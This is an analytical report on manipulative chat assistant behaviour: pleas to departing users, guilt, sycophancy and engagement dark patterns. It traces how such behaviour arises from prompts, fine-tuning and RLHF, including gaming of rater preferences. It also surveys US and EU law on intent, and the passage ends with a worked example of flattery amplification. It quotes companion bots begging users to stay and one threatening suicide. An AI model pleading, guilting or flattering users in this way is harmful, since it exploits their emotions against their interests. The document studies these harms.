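# Telling designed manipulation from training side effects in chat assistants

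## What a manipulative chatbot behaviour is and the four ways one can arise

A chat assistant is a product that lets the public talk with a language model. Chat assistants include general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. Most of what these products write is ordinary help or conversation, but some of it flatters users in ways that harm them, makes them feel guilty, or keeps them in a conversation they were trying to leave. An auditor, regulator or judge who finds this behaviour may need to work out how it got into the product.

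Suppose a user types "I'm going to head off now" and a companion app replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) took this reply from an audit of popular apps and then tested it on participants in an experiment. An employee may have written an instruction telling the app to plead, or training may have rewarded replies that kept people talking, without anyone at the company thinking about goodbyes. The study worked from the apps' output and left open whether optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning had produced the pleas, and whether the designers knew how common they were.

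In this report, a manipulative behaviour is a tendency of a chat assistant to steer users into choices against their interests by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting them. Sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is one kind. We call it a tendency because a language model picks its words by probability. The same goodbye can draw a plea to stay in one conversation and a plain farewell in another, so a single screenshot proves that the behaviour is possible and little more. The behaviour must also work against the user's interests, so jealousy doesn't count when the user asked for it by setting up a role-play with a jealous lover. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 34 people shown pairs of manipulative and neutral replies, most resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group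 accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or fun.

### From buttons to sentences

The vocabulary for manipulative chatbot behaviour comes from web design. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, proposed the term "dark patterns" in a blog post in July 2010. Designers already used "antipatterns" for bad design that came from laziness or error. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, wanted a separate term for design carefully built to trick people, using a good grasp of psychology. His examples included airlines that slip insurance into the customer's basket and mailing systems that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. The term therefore implied intent from the start. It has since entered legislation, including the EU's Digital Services Act and California's privacy law (Deceptive Patterns, *Dr Harry Brignull*), though legal definitions differ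 on whether intent matters.

Chat assistants can contain the same kind of dark patterns as websites. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows a pop-up suggesting a break after a long session. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), point out that the button for carrying on is large, black and marked "keep chatting", while the option to stop is small text with no outline that reads "This was helpful". People chose that design and wording, so an investigator can ask for the design files and expect to find names in them. In his later book *Deceptive Patterns*, in the chapter *A primer on design industry terminology*, Brignull says that the product manager should know why a pattern exists and how it makes money, which can help an investigator decide whom to subpoena.

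A generated sentence may have no human author. When the user says goodbye, the model generates "Please don't leave, I need you!" word by word, and there may be no file in which an employee wrote that sentence.

Some of the older cases were accidental, though. Brignull allows that some deceptive patterns are "profitable accidents", in which a careless writer fails to explain the charges in a subscription offer, revenue jumps, and the business comes to depend on the money without understanding where it came from. Much of the rest comes from choosing designs by metrics. An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. *Deceptive Patterns* describes how such a test picks whichever version does better on the chosen number, with no check on whether users are better off. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) presume that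 this is why the patterns spread.

In *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää examined how four of the most cited works in the field treat the designer's state of mind. The explanations they found included malice, pressure from clients and managers, lack of skill, accident and even a wish to help users. They also found that scholars tend to assert intent, or its absence, without evidence. This literature often leaves unclear whether "the designer" means an individual, a team or the whole business.

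So manipulation on the web did not always have a culprit, but a person had written each version that went into the test, including the one that won. With a language model, a company can select for a manipulative sentence that nobody wrote.

### The layers behind a reply

Several layers of work shape what a chat assistant writes, and people at the company control them to very different degrees.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. That text includes many people begging each other not to go, so a pretrained model can already produce such a plea. The company chose the texts, at least in bulk, but it did not pick out those scenes. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples of how the assistant should answer. OpenAI's description of its own process, which the programmer Simon Willison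 quoted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, includes "ideal responses written by humans" at this stage. Specific people wrote those examples, so if a contractor wrote fifty tearful goodbyes for a companion app, someone can find them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several answers to the same message, and people mark which they prefer. The company usually uses these preferences to train a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer and gives it a score, called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the chat model in small steps so that its answers score higher. Nobody has to write a plea, or even read one, for the model to learn to make them. If the raters preferred affectionate goodbyes to brisk ones, the score will reflect that preference, and the model may end up more affectionate than any rater would have wanted.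 A company can also base the score on an engagement metric instead of raters' opinions, such as session length or the share of users who return each day.

Once the model is trained, the company gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt, which are placed before the user's first message. They are in plain language and are the closest thing a chat assistant has to a written order. Many products add memory, which gives the model details from earlier conversations and can make a generic plea personal. On platforms where users create characters for each other, the author of a persona may not work for the company. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen young adults about their romances with AI companions. When one of them tried to leave a character, it threatened suicide. Another user had created that character, modelling it on a figure from a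 book who had a mental illness.

The app around the model is ordinary software. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps screen by screen. When a user closes a chat in one of them, HiWaifu, the app shows a prompt to talk to similar characters. This serves roughly the same purpose as a chatbot's plea when the user says goodbye, and its origin is clear because a programmer had to code it.

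The layers also affect each other. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI boyfriend who would block her after a quarrel, so that she had to win him back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day, and quarrels used them up quickly, after which she had to pay. Someone at the company set the message limit, but that doesn't show that anyone intended the quarrels.

Last, a developer may use an A/B test to decide which version reaches the public. In May 2025, after withdrawing a ChatGPT update for sycophancy, OpenAI said that it tries promising models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Such a test compares whole versions, which can differ in several layers at once. The withdrawn update changed both the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the system prompt, according to the newsletter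 Interconnects. When two layers change together, the date a behaviour appeared does not show which of them caused it.

### Definitions that leave intent out

Researchers who study chat assistants have mostly stopped asking about intent. The CDT report, from May 2026, is the fullest catalogue so far. Joshi and colleagues gathered existing lists of dark patterns from other technologies and kept those that could apply to chatbots. They arrived at 37 patterns in five groups: exploitation of data and memory, misleading information, loss of autonomy for the sake of engagement, false social and emotional connection, and coercive monetisation. Because they take the user's point of view, they include patterns whether or not anyone intended them. The list therefore covers login streaks, which a company has to build, as well as sycophancy and fabricated facts, which training can produce without anyone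 intending it. For a few of the patterns, such as making users pay to avoid losing something they already have, Joshi and colleagues had no observed case in a chatbot.

Similarly, Shi and colleagues define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer users toward beliefs, decisions or behaviours they might not otherwise adopt. They include both kinds because training data and model internals are opaque, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a behaviour was designed or emergent, but they can observe its effect on users. Rauh and colleagues also borrow a definition that applies "regardless of designer intent".

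Leaving intent out of the definition is right for measuring harm or deciding what to fix, because a user who stays up until two comforting a chatbot loses the same sleep whether or not anyone intended it. But such a definition is not enough to determine who is responsible. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study disagreed about this, variously blaming companies and developers, the model itself, and users.

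Joshi and colleagues infer from differences between platforms that design choices often underlie manipulation, even when a particular behaviour came from the model. If manipulation simply came with language models, they argue, every product should show it to much the same degree. The farewell study offers some support, since one of its six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, never pleaded.

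The argument helps rebut a company's claim that its model could not have behaved otherwise, but it is weaker evidence of what the company intended. Two firms' chatbots can behave differently because one firm wrote "be clingy" into its system prompt, but also because the firms started from different base models, hired different raters, or host different user-made characters. The term "design choice" also covers training for session length and not testing how the chatbot responds to goodbyes, neither of which is the same as choosing to make it plead with users to stay.

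### Why "designed or emergent" is too coarse

The usual question of whether a behaviour was designed or emerged by itself groups together companies that did and knew different things. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction between intentional manipulation, where developers deliberately optimise for outcomes such as engagement or persuasion, and inadvertent manipulation, which developers did not foresee. Under these definitions, a company that trained for screen time is in the same class as one that scripted guilt trips. A company that discovered the guilt trips later and left them in because the numbers were good does not clearly fit either class. The term "emergent" is also too broad, because it can cover a company that was warned, a company that found out and a company that never knew.

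These cases also differ in what the company expected when it chose its goals and what it knew afterwards. The same plea at goodbye could therefore have arisen in four ways.

| Origin | What happened at the company | How the plea got there |
|---|---|---|
| Specified behaviour | Someone asked for the manipulation, in instructions, training examples or scoring rules. | A developer writes in the system prompt that the character should sound hurt when the user leaves. |
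| Foreseen side effect | Nobody asked for it, but the company expected it from a goal it chose. | Managers decide to train for longer sessions after a researcher warns them that the model will start to cling. |
| Retained side effect | Nobody planned it, but the company noticed it and kept it. | Staff find pleas in the test transcripts, see that users stay longer, and ship the version anyway. |
| Unnoticed side effect | It arose in training, and the company did not know of it. | Raters happened to favour affectionate replies, and nobody ever tested a goodbye. |

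The four names are working labels with no legal standing, and neither Joshi and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues sort behaviours this way. The user sees the same words in all four cases, so a transcript alone will rarely show how the behaviour arose.

Some cases are hard to classify. An A/B test might favour the pleading version because its users return more often, while nobody reads the conversations. The company then knows that more users return but not that the chatbot pleads with them, so this is an unnoticed side effect, even though that seems to reward a company for not looking. (Brignull's careless subscription offer is the same case on a website.) A law may well be harsher than this classification on a company that should have looked. A character written by another user is hard to classify for a different reason, because the person who specified the behaviour is outside the company.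 We can still classify the company's own part, starting with whether it knew what the character was doing.

A behaviour can also change category while its wording stays the same, so a finding about its origin has to include dates. A plea that began as an unnoticed side effect becomes a retained one if the company learns of it and decides to leave it in. It becomes specified if a developer then likes it enough to add it to the training examples. Teasers at the end of ChatGPT's answers are a milder case. Joshi and colleagues reproduce one in which the model mentions a piece of information and adds "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". Users complained that such endings were there to drive engagement. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to cut back on them, as Particle.news reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. The announcement doesn't establish how the habit began,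 but it shows that OpenAI knew about it by then, so any teasers that remained after that date were no longer unnoticed. Whether they count as retained depends on what OpenAI did next and how quickly, since a company that is removing a behaviour has not chosen to keep it.

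## What each legal rule asks about intent

An investigator who finds manipulative behaviour should read the applicable rule before working out how the behaviour arose. Under many consumer-protection rules, a company breaks the law if its product is likely to mislead people, whatever anyone at the company intended, so the investigator does not need to trace the behaviour through training to establish a breach. Other rules require that someone knew of the behaviour or wanted it.

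The mental element (what someone must have known or intended) can also differ within a single statute. Legislators often let a regulator stop a practice without proving any state of mind, but require proof of knowledge or wilfulness before the company pays a penalty. It is therefore necessary to look up the mental element for both breach and penalties.

### American consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bars unfair or deceptive practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires intent.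 If a companion app falsely tells a user that cancelling will erase her other purchases, the company cannot defend itself by showing that no employee wrote the sentence.

A message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" is harder for the FTC to challenge, for reasons unrelated to intent. An adult who knows she is talking to software may not be misled by it, so the FTC would probably have to argue that the message is unfair rather than deceptive. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone is ordinarily not enough, so the agency would want evidence of other harm, such as money spent or damage to health.

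Penalties depend much more on what the company knew. For a first violation of section 5 alone, the FTC can order the company to stop but cannot collect a civil penalty. If the company broke one of the agency's specific rules, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation, provided the company had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The same applies to the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to offer a simple way to cancel. A company could therefore face penalties if its companion chatbot pleads with users over several screens when they try to cancel.

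Under these provisions, the FTC must show that the company knew the practice was unlawful, or that the circumstances imply it knew. An email in which staff discuss the chatbot's pleas shows that they knew the facts, but not that they knew the law forbade the practice. The agency sometimes sends companies notices of earlier decisions against similar conduct, so that they can hardly deny knowing about those decisions. Once the FTC has a final order against the company itself, it can collect penalties for any breach of that order without proving knowledge.

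Most state consumer-protection acts require no intent for a violation but allow more money if the company acted knowingly or wilfully. In Massachusetts, a court that finds a wilful or knowing violation must award two to three times the consumer's damages. Kentucky's attorney general can recover up to $2,000 per violation, but only for wilful ones. In Texas, a consumer who proves a deceptive practice recovers economic losses. If the company acted knowingly, the consumer can also recover for mental anguish and up to three times the economic losses, and if it acted intentionally, the court can treble both. A Texas jury could therefore award quite different sums for the same plea, depending on whether the company scripted it, noticed it and kept it, or never noticed it.

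Some state rules make intent part of the violation itself. In Illinois, a claim that a company concealed a fact requires that the company intended consumers to rely on the concealment, and it can hardly have that intent about a behaviour it has never noticed. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user to self-harm as an unintended side effect of its training, its maker probably has not broken this rule, however terrible the result.

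### California's privacy regulations

California's rules on dark patterns take a middle course on intent, and their distinctions come close to the four origins set out above. Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* reproduces section 7004(c), under which an interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing the user's autonomy or choice. The business's intent is "not determinative", but it is a factor to consider. If the business did not intend the effect but knows of it and does not remedy it, the interface may still be a dark pattern. "Deliberate ignorance" of the effect may also count against the business.

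A plea written into the system prompt would be intended. A plea that staff found and left alone, a retained side effect, falls under the clause on known and unremedied effects. The clause on deliberate ignorance could apply to a company that saw users return more often after an update and deliberately avoided reading the conversations. Failure to notice is weaker evidence, though the interface can still be a dark pattern because of its effect alone.

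National Law Review's *California Regulator Cautions Businesses Against the Use of Dark Patterns* (2024) reports that California's privacy regulator has looked to the effect on consumers, not the business's intent. However, the statute behind the regulation uses the phrase "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect", which could suggest that someone must have designed the interface to mislead. The California Privacy Protection Agency amended section 7004 of the regulation in its 2025 rulemaking (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*), so exact quotations should come from the agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the edition in force since 1 January.

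Despite their general wording, these regulations govern only how businesses take privacy requests and obtain consent. They would apply to a companion chatbot that coaxes a user into letting the company sell her chat history, but probably not to one that only begs her to stay up talking. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. Intent also affects the maximum fine, which the privacy act sets at $2,500 per violation and $7,500 per intentional violation, before adjustment for inflation.

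### State laws on companion chatbots

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with laws specific to companion chatbots by the middle of 2026. California's law requires disclosures and suicide-prevention protocols but lacks the stronger prohibitions on manipulative engagement in Washington's and Oregon's laws, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains. Those two laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

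The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in the state or controls access to it. The bill defines a companion chatbot by its humanlike responses and its ability to sustain a relationship across conversations, so a general assistant with memory may well qualify. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, or directs the product to minors, it must take "reasonable measures" to prohibit manipulative engagement techniques. This duty applies even if the operator does not know that its chatbot manipulates anyone.

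The statute then lists eight techniques. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete the account. This describes the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues collected, and it doesn't refer to purpose. Three other items do: excessive praise "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use, outputs "designed to" promote isolation or dependence, and statements "designed to" discourage breaks. If a chatbot learned to praise users excessively because raters liked compliments, it is unclear whether anyone designed the praise to foster attachment. A court could interpret "designed to" as referring to the operator's purpose or to the effect such praise tends to have.

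But the narrower reading may not protect the operator. The word "including" introduces the list, and the general definition before it covers techniques that "cause" the chatbot to prolong an emotional relationship. Washington's attorney general could argue that undesigned praise falls under this general wording. The operator would answer that the legislature wouldn't have written "designed to" three times if the phrase made no difference.

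The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) similarly requires a particular purpose for some conduct but not all. An operator who knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor must take reasonable measures against systems of rewards or affirmations that have "the purpose of reinforcing behavior" or maximising time spent. The operator must also take such measures against messages of simulated distress when the user tries to leave, whether or not they have such a purpose.

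An earlier text of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546* provided that an operator "may not cause" a companion to do these things. The change to "reasonable measures" shifts the focus from the operator's actions to its precautions. A company that has never tested how its chatbot responds to a goodbye can violate the final version through that neglect, even if it doesn't know that the chatbot pleads with users to stay. A company that tested for pleas, found them and trained most of them away may comply even if a few still get through.

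Neither Oregon nor Washington requires wilfulness for the basic remedy. In Oregon, a person injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, and individuals can sue (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). The court may triple their damages, subject to a $25,000 cap, without finding that the operator acted wilfully.

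### Negligence, defective design and punitive damages

Many lawsuits over chatbots rely on older law. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that plaintiffs typically sue for both product liability, alleging defective design and failure to warn, and negligence, alleging that the company failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against harm the company should have foreseen. A jury compares the company with a careful one, so a company can be negligent over a side effect it never noticed if a careful company would have noticed it. Evidence that the company did know makes the claim easier to prove, because it mostly settles whether the harm was foreseeable.

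A design defect claim concerns the product, so the plaintiff need not prove that anyone wanted the chatbot to manipulate. In many states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. That design may come from the company's own tests, for instance if the company tried a version without the pleas and rejected it. In some states, the test is instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Defendants may dispute whether a chat assistant is a "product". A failure-to-warn claim usually depends on whether the company knew or should have known about the risks.

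Punitive damages, which a court awards to punish and deter, depend on the defendant's state of mind, and the standard differs by state. In California, the plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice, and malice includes despicable conduct with wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for, authorised or ratified the conduct. A junior engineer's message that the assistant pressures users to stay when they say goodbye would not be enough by itself, but it might be if an executive read it and decided to ship. A foreseen or retained side effect can therefore support punitive damages, while an unnoticed one seldom will, even where the company must pay ordinary compensation.

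### Platform, consumer and product law in the European Union

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67 in the Act's preamble describes dark patterns as practices that impair this ability "either on purpose or in effect". A regulator need not prove intent to find an infringement, but to fine a very large platform, the Commission must find that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently.

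Many chat assistants probably fall outside Article 25. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, and a private conversation with a model is not disseminated to the public. A companion app with a public library of user-made characters looks more like a platform, at least for the library, and a chatbot built into a social network is part of a platform's interface. But Article 25 exempts most small companies and does not cover practices that fall under EU consumer or data-protection law, so it applies to little of what a commercial companion app does.

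The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fills much of this gap. It applies to any trader dealing with consumers, and a court can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission notes that an authority need not prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour either. The practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's "transactional decision". An assistant's plea to keep a subscription fits that term more obviously than a plea to keep talking for free.

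The Commission wants to settle the point. On 11 November 2026 it proposed a Digital Fairness Act, announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), that would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. If that wording survives, a companion chatbot that guilts a user into another hour of conversation will have influenced a decision the law protects, even if the user never pays anything.

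Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this would bind every trader with an online interface, whether or not it runs a platform, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Because the test is likelihood, a breach would not depend on the company's purpose. A sentence the model generates may not count as part of the "interface", a word that more readily suggests buttons and menus. No investigator can use the Act yet, because the European Parliament and the member states have not taken positions and it would apply only twelve months after entering into force.

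The new Product Liability Directive is much closer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after its release, and under recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer therefore cannot defeat a claim by saying that it never asked the product to behave that way. It has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but this standard is objective, so showing that its own staff hadn't looked is not enough.

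The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, along with some losses of property and data. A user later diagnosed with depression might have a claim, but one who only felt guilty for an evening does not. Because companies often update chat assistants, the parties may also have to dispute which version caused the harm and when it reached the market.

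### Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. It binds both providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use one professionally. The ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A material distortion of people's behaviour must be "the objective, or the effect" of using them. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

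"Purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate, while "or the effect" suggests that intent is not required. The difference hardly matters for a plea that a developer wrote. A plea that the model learned in training can certainly affect users, but it is unclear whose purpose it would serve.

Recital 29 does not mention techniques that a system learned by itself. It refers to "manipulative or deceptive techniques" without the word "purposefully", and it makes clear that the provider need not have intended significant harm. It also says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system that the provider could not control or reasonably foresee. This gives the provider little help with a habit acquired in training, because the habit is inside the system. It also suggests that the legislators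 considered the intention to distort behaviour relevant and were willing to assume it in ordinary cases.

The Commission's guidelines address learned techniques directly. The Commission considers techniques purposefully manipulative if they are designed to undermine people's autonomy or "objectively aim" to do so, and it reads the ban as including systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It argues that the article prohibits systems that deploy certain techniques, and that the system itself, rather than its maker, may deploy them. The Commission gives the examples of a model that learns manipulation because its training data contain many instances of it, and one that learns it because manipulative answers are a way to "game" the human ratings in RLHF.

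The ban does not cover manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission interprets the words "or the effect" to mean that a provider's intent is sufficient for the ban to apply but not necessary. In its example, a well-being chatbot pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack. The ban would apply even if the provider never intended this, provided it had failed to take suitable precautions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate.

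Some of the Act's text supports this reading. The AI system is the subject of the verb "deploys", and the Act defines an AI system as one that may pursue implicit as well as explicit objectives, so it isn't absurd to speak of a technique that serves the system's objective but no person's. The legislative history also supports it. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to distort behaviour, and the legislators widened it to include distortion that is merely an effect, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts.

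But the legislators also added "purposefully manipulative" techniques to the proposal, and the Commission's reading gives "purposefully" almost no effect. A narrower reading, which gives both expressions some effect, is that somebody must have chosen the manipulative technique on purpose but need not have intended its effect on users' behaviour. Suppose a writer scripts tearful goodbyes to make a character more lifelike, and users start neglecting their sleep and their jobs. The ban could apply because the writer chose the technique on purpose, even though the distortion was only its effect. The ban could not apply if the goodbyes came out of training and nobody knew of them.

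Other evidence favours the narrower reading. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, also contains "the objective, or the effect" but omits "purposefully", so the word is hard to dismiss as redundant in Article 5(1)(a). The equally authoritative French and German versions use *délibérément* ("deliberately") and *absichtlich* ("intentionally"). The Commission advises interpreting the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Its exception for incidental manipulation depends on precautions that the article doesn't mention, and although failing to take them can be careless, it doesn't make an accidental technique purposeful.

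The Commission's reading is more convincing for manipulation that training rewarded than for manipulation the model copied. If the reward signal rose with session length and pleas to stay made sessions longer, training selected those pleas for their effect on users. "Objectively aim" is a fair description of that, even if no employee thought about goodbyes. If the model only repeats pleas from its pretraining text, nothing selected them for their effect on users, and calling them purposeful stretches the term too far. The guidelines treat both cases as the same thing. They are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

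Of the four origins, a specified behaviour satisfies "purposefully" on either reading. A retained side effect very likely does too, because a company that ships a technique it knows about has chosen to use it, and a foreseen one probably does for much the same reason. The dispute matters most for the unnoticed side effect, though a regulator may be able to avoid relying on the word in that case. The Commission treats "deceptive techniques" as a separate category from purposefully manipulative ones, so a companion that claims to be a real person in love with the user could count as deceptive, although a company would reply that "purposefully" applies to both adjectives. Article 5(1)(b) may apply where the users are children, or are vulnerable because of a disability or their social or economic situation.

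In either case the regulator must still prove that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely, and a single guilt-laden goodbye will rarely cause such harm. But under the guidelines psychological harm can accumulate, as when a companion app makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour. If there is a breach, intent matters again in setting the fine, because Article 99(7) includes whether the infringement was intentional or negligent among the factors to consider.

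### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | Mental element for breach | Mental element for penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Most businesses in US commerce | None | For breaking an FTC rule, actual or fairly implied knowledge that the practice is unlawful. For breaking an order against the company itself, none. |
| State consumer-protection acts | Businesses dealing with the state's consumers | Usually none, with exceptions such as concealment in Illinois | Often knowledge or wilfulness, for higher damages or for any civil penalty |
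| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Developers and deployers of AI systems | An intentional aim to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Nothing beyond the intent needed for breach |
| California privacy regulations, section 7004 | Businesses subject to the state's privacy act | None required, but intent, unremedied knowledge and deliberate ignorance count | Intent raises the maximum fine |
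| Washington HB 2225, from 1 January 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Knowledge that the user is a minor, unless the product is directed to minors, and a lack of reasonable measures. Three listed techniques must be "designed to" have their effect. | None |
| Oregon SB 1546, from 1 January 2027 | Operators of AI companions | Knowledge of, or reason to believe in, the user's minority, and a lack of reasonable measures. Rewards must have a purpose. | None for statutory damages |
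| Negligence (US) | Anyone who owes the user a duty of care | Failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | For punitive damages in California, conscious disregard of safety or worse |
| Design defect (US) | Makers and sellers of products | None, though many states require a foreseeable risk | The same as for negligence |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except most small companies | None | For Commission fines on very large platforms, intention or negligence |
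| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders dealing with EU consumers | None needed for an order to stop | Depends on national law |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposal) | Every trader with an online interface | None | Not yet settled |
| Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software developers | None | Compensation only |
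| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Disputed. None in the Commission's view, but on a narrower reading someone must have chosen the technique on purpose. | Intention or negligence affects the size of the fine |

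## How training produces manipulation that nobody planned

A company whose chatbot pleads with departing users may say that nobody asked for the pleas and that they came out of training. To judge that claim, an investigator needs to know what training can produce without anyone planning it. Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a dominant behavior in the finished model, and a model can learn to manipulate only the users who are susceptible to it. Researchers have worked out the basic mechanism mathematically and reproduced it in experiments, mostly with small models and simulated users.

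### How raters' choices become a score

In RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers, and the company fits a reward model to their choices. Developers usually assume that scores and choices are related by the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, raters should choose A half the time. If A scores 0.1 higher, they should choose it 52.5% of the time, and if it scores 1 higher, 73%.

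The company knows the choices but not the scores, so it uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with an equally good plain one a thousand times, and pick the flattering one 525 times. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(525/475), or about 0.1. Few raters need to like flattery for this to happen. If 5% of raters always choose the flattering answer and the other 95% choose at random, the flattering answer is chosen 52.5% of the time on average.

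Raters can lean towards agreement for ordinary reasons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that a rater may find an agreeable answer more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, as happens when a user presses a thumbs-up button.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

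If training only raised the scores of the chat model's answers, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. Training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this distance. A smaller β weakens the penalty, which allows stronger optimisation.

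This problem has an exact solution, which textbooks such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derive:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to message x, and π(y|x) is the same probability after training. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the trained probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). To see why this is the best possible result, substitute it into the objective. The objective then equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the model in training and this solution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other model can do better. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so in their paper a larger β means harder optimisation.)

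Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers flatter the user, and a flattering answer earns 0.1 more reward than a plain one. The odds of flattery start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 97% |

The raters are the same in every row and preferred flattery 52.5% of the time, but at β = 0.02 the model flatters 97% of the time. An engineer who lowers β to make the assistant more helpful can therefore turn occasional flattery into a constant habit without thinking about flattery. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so readers can learn very little from a company's β unless it also discloses the scale of its rewards.

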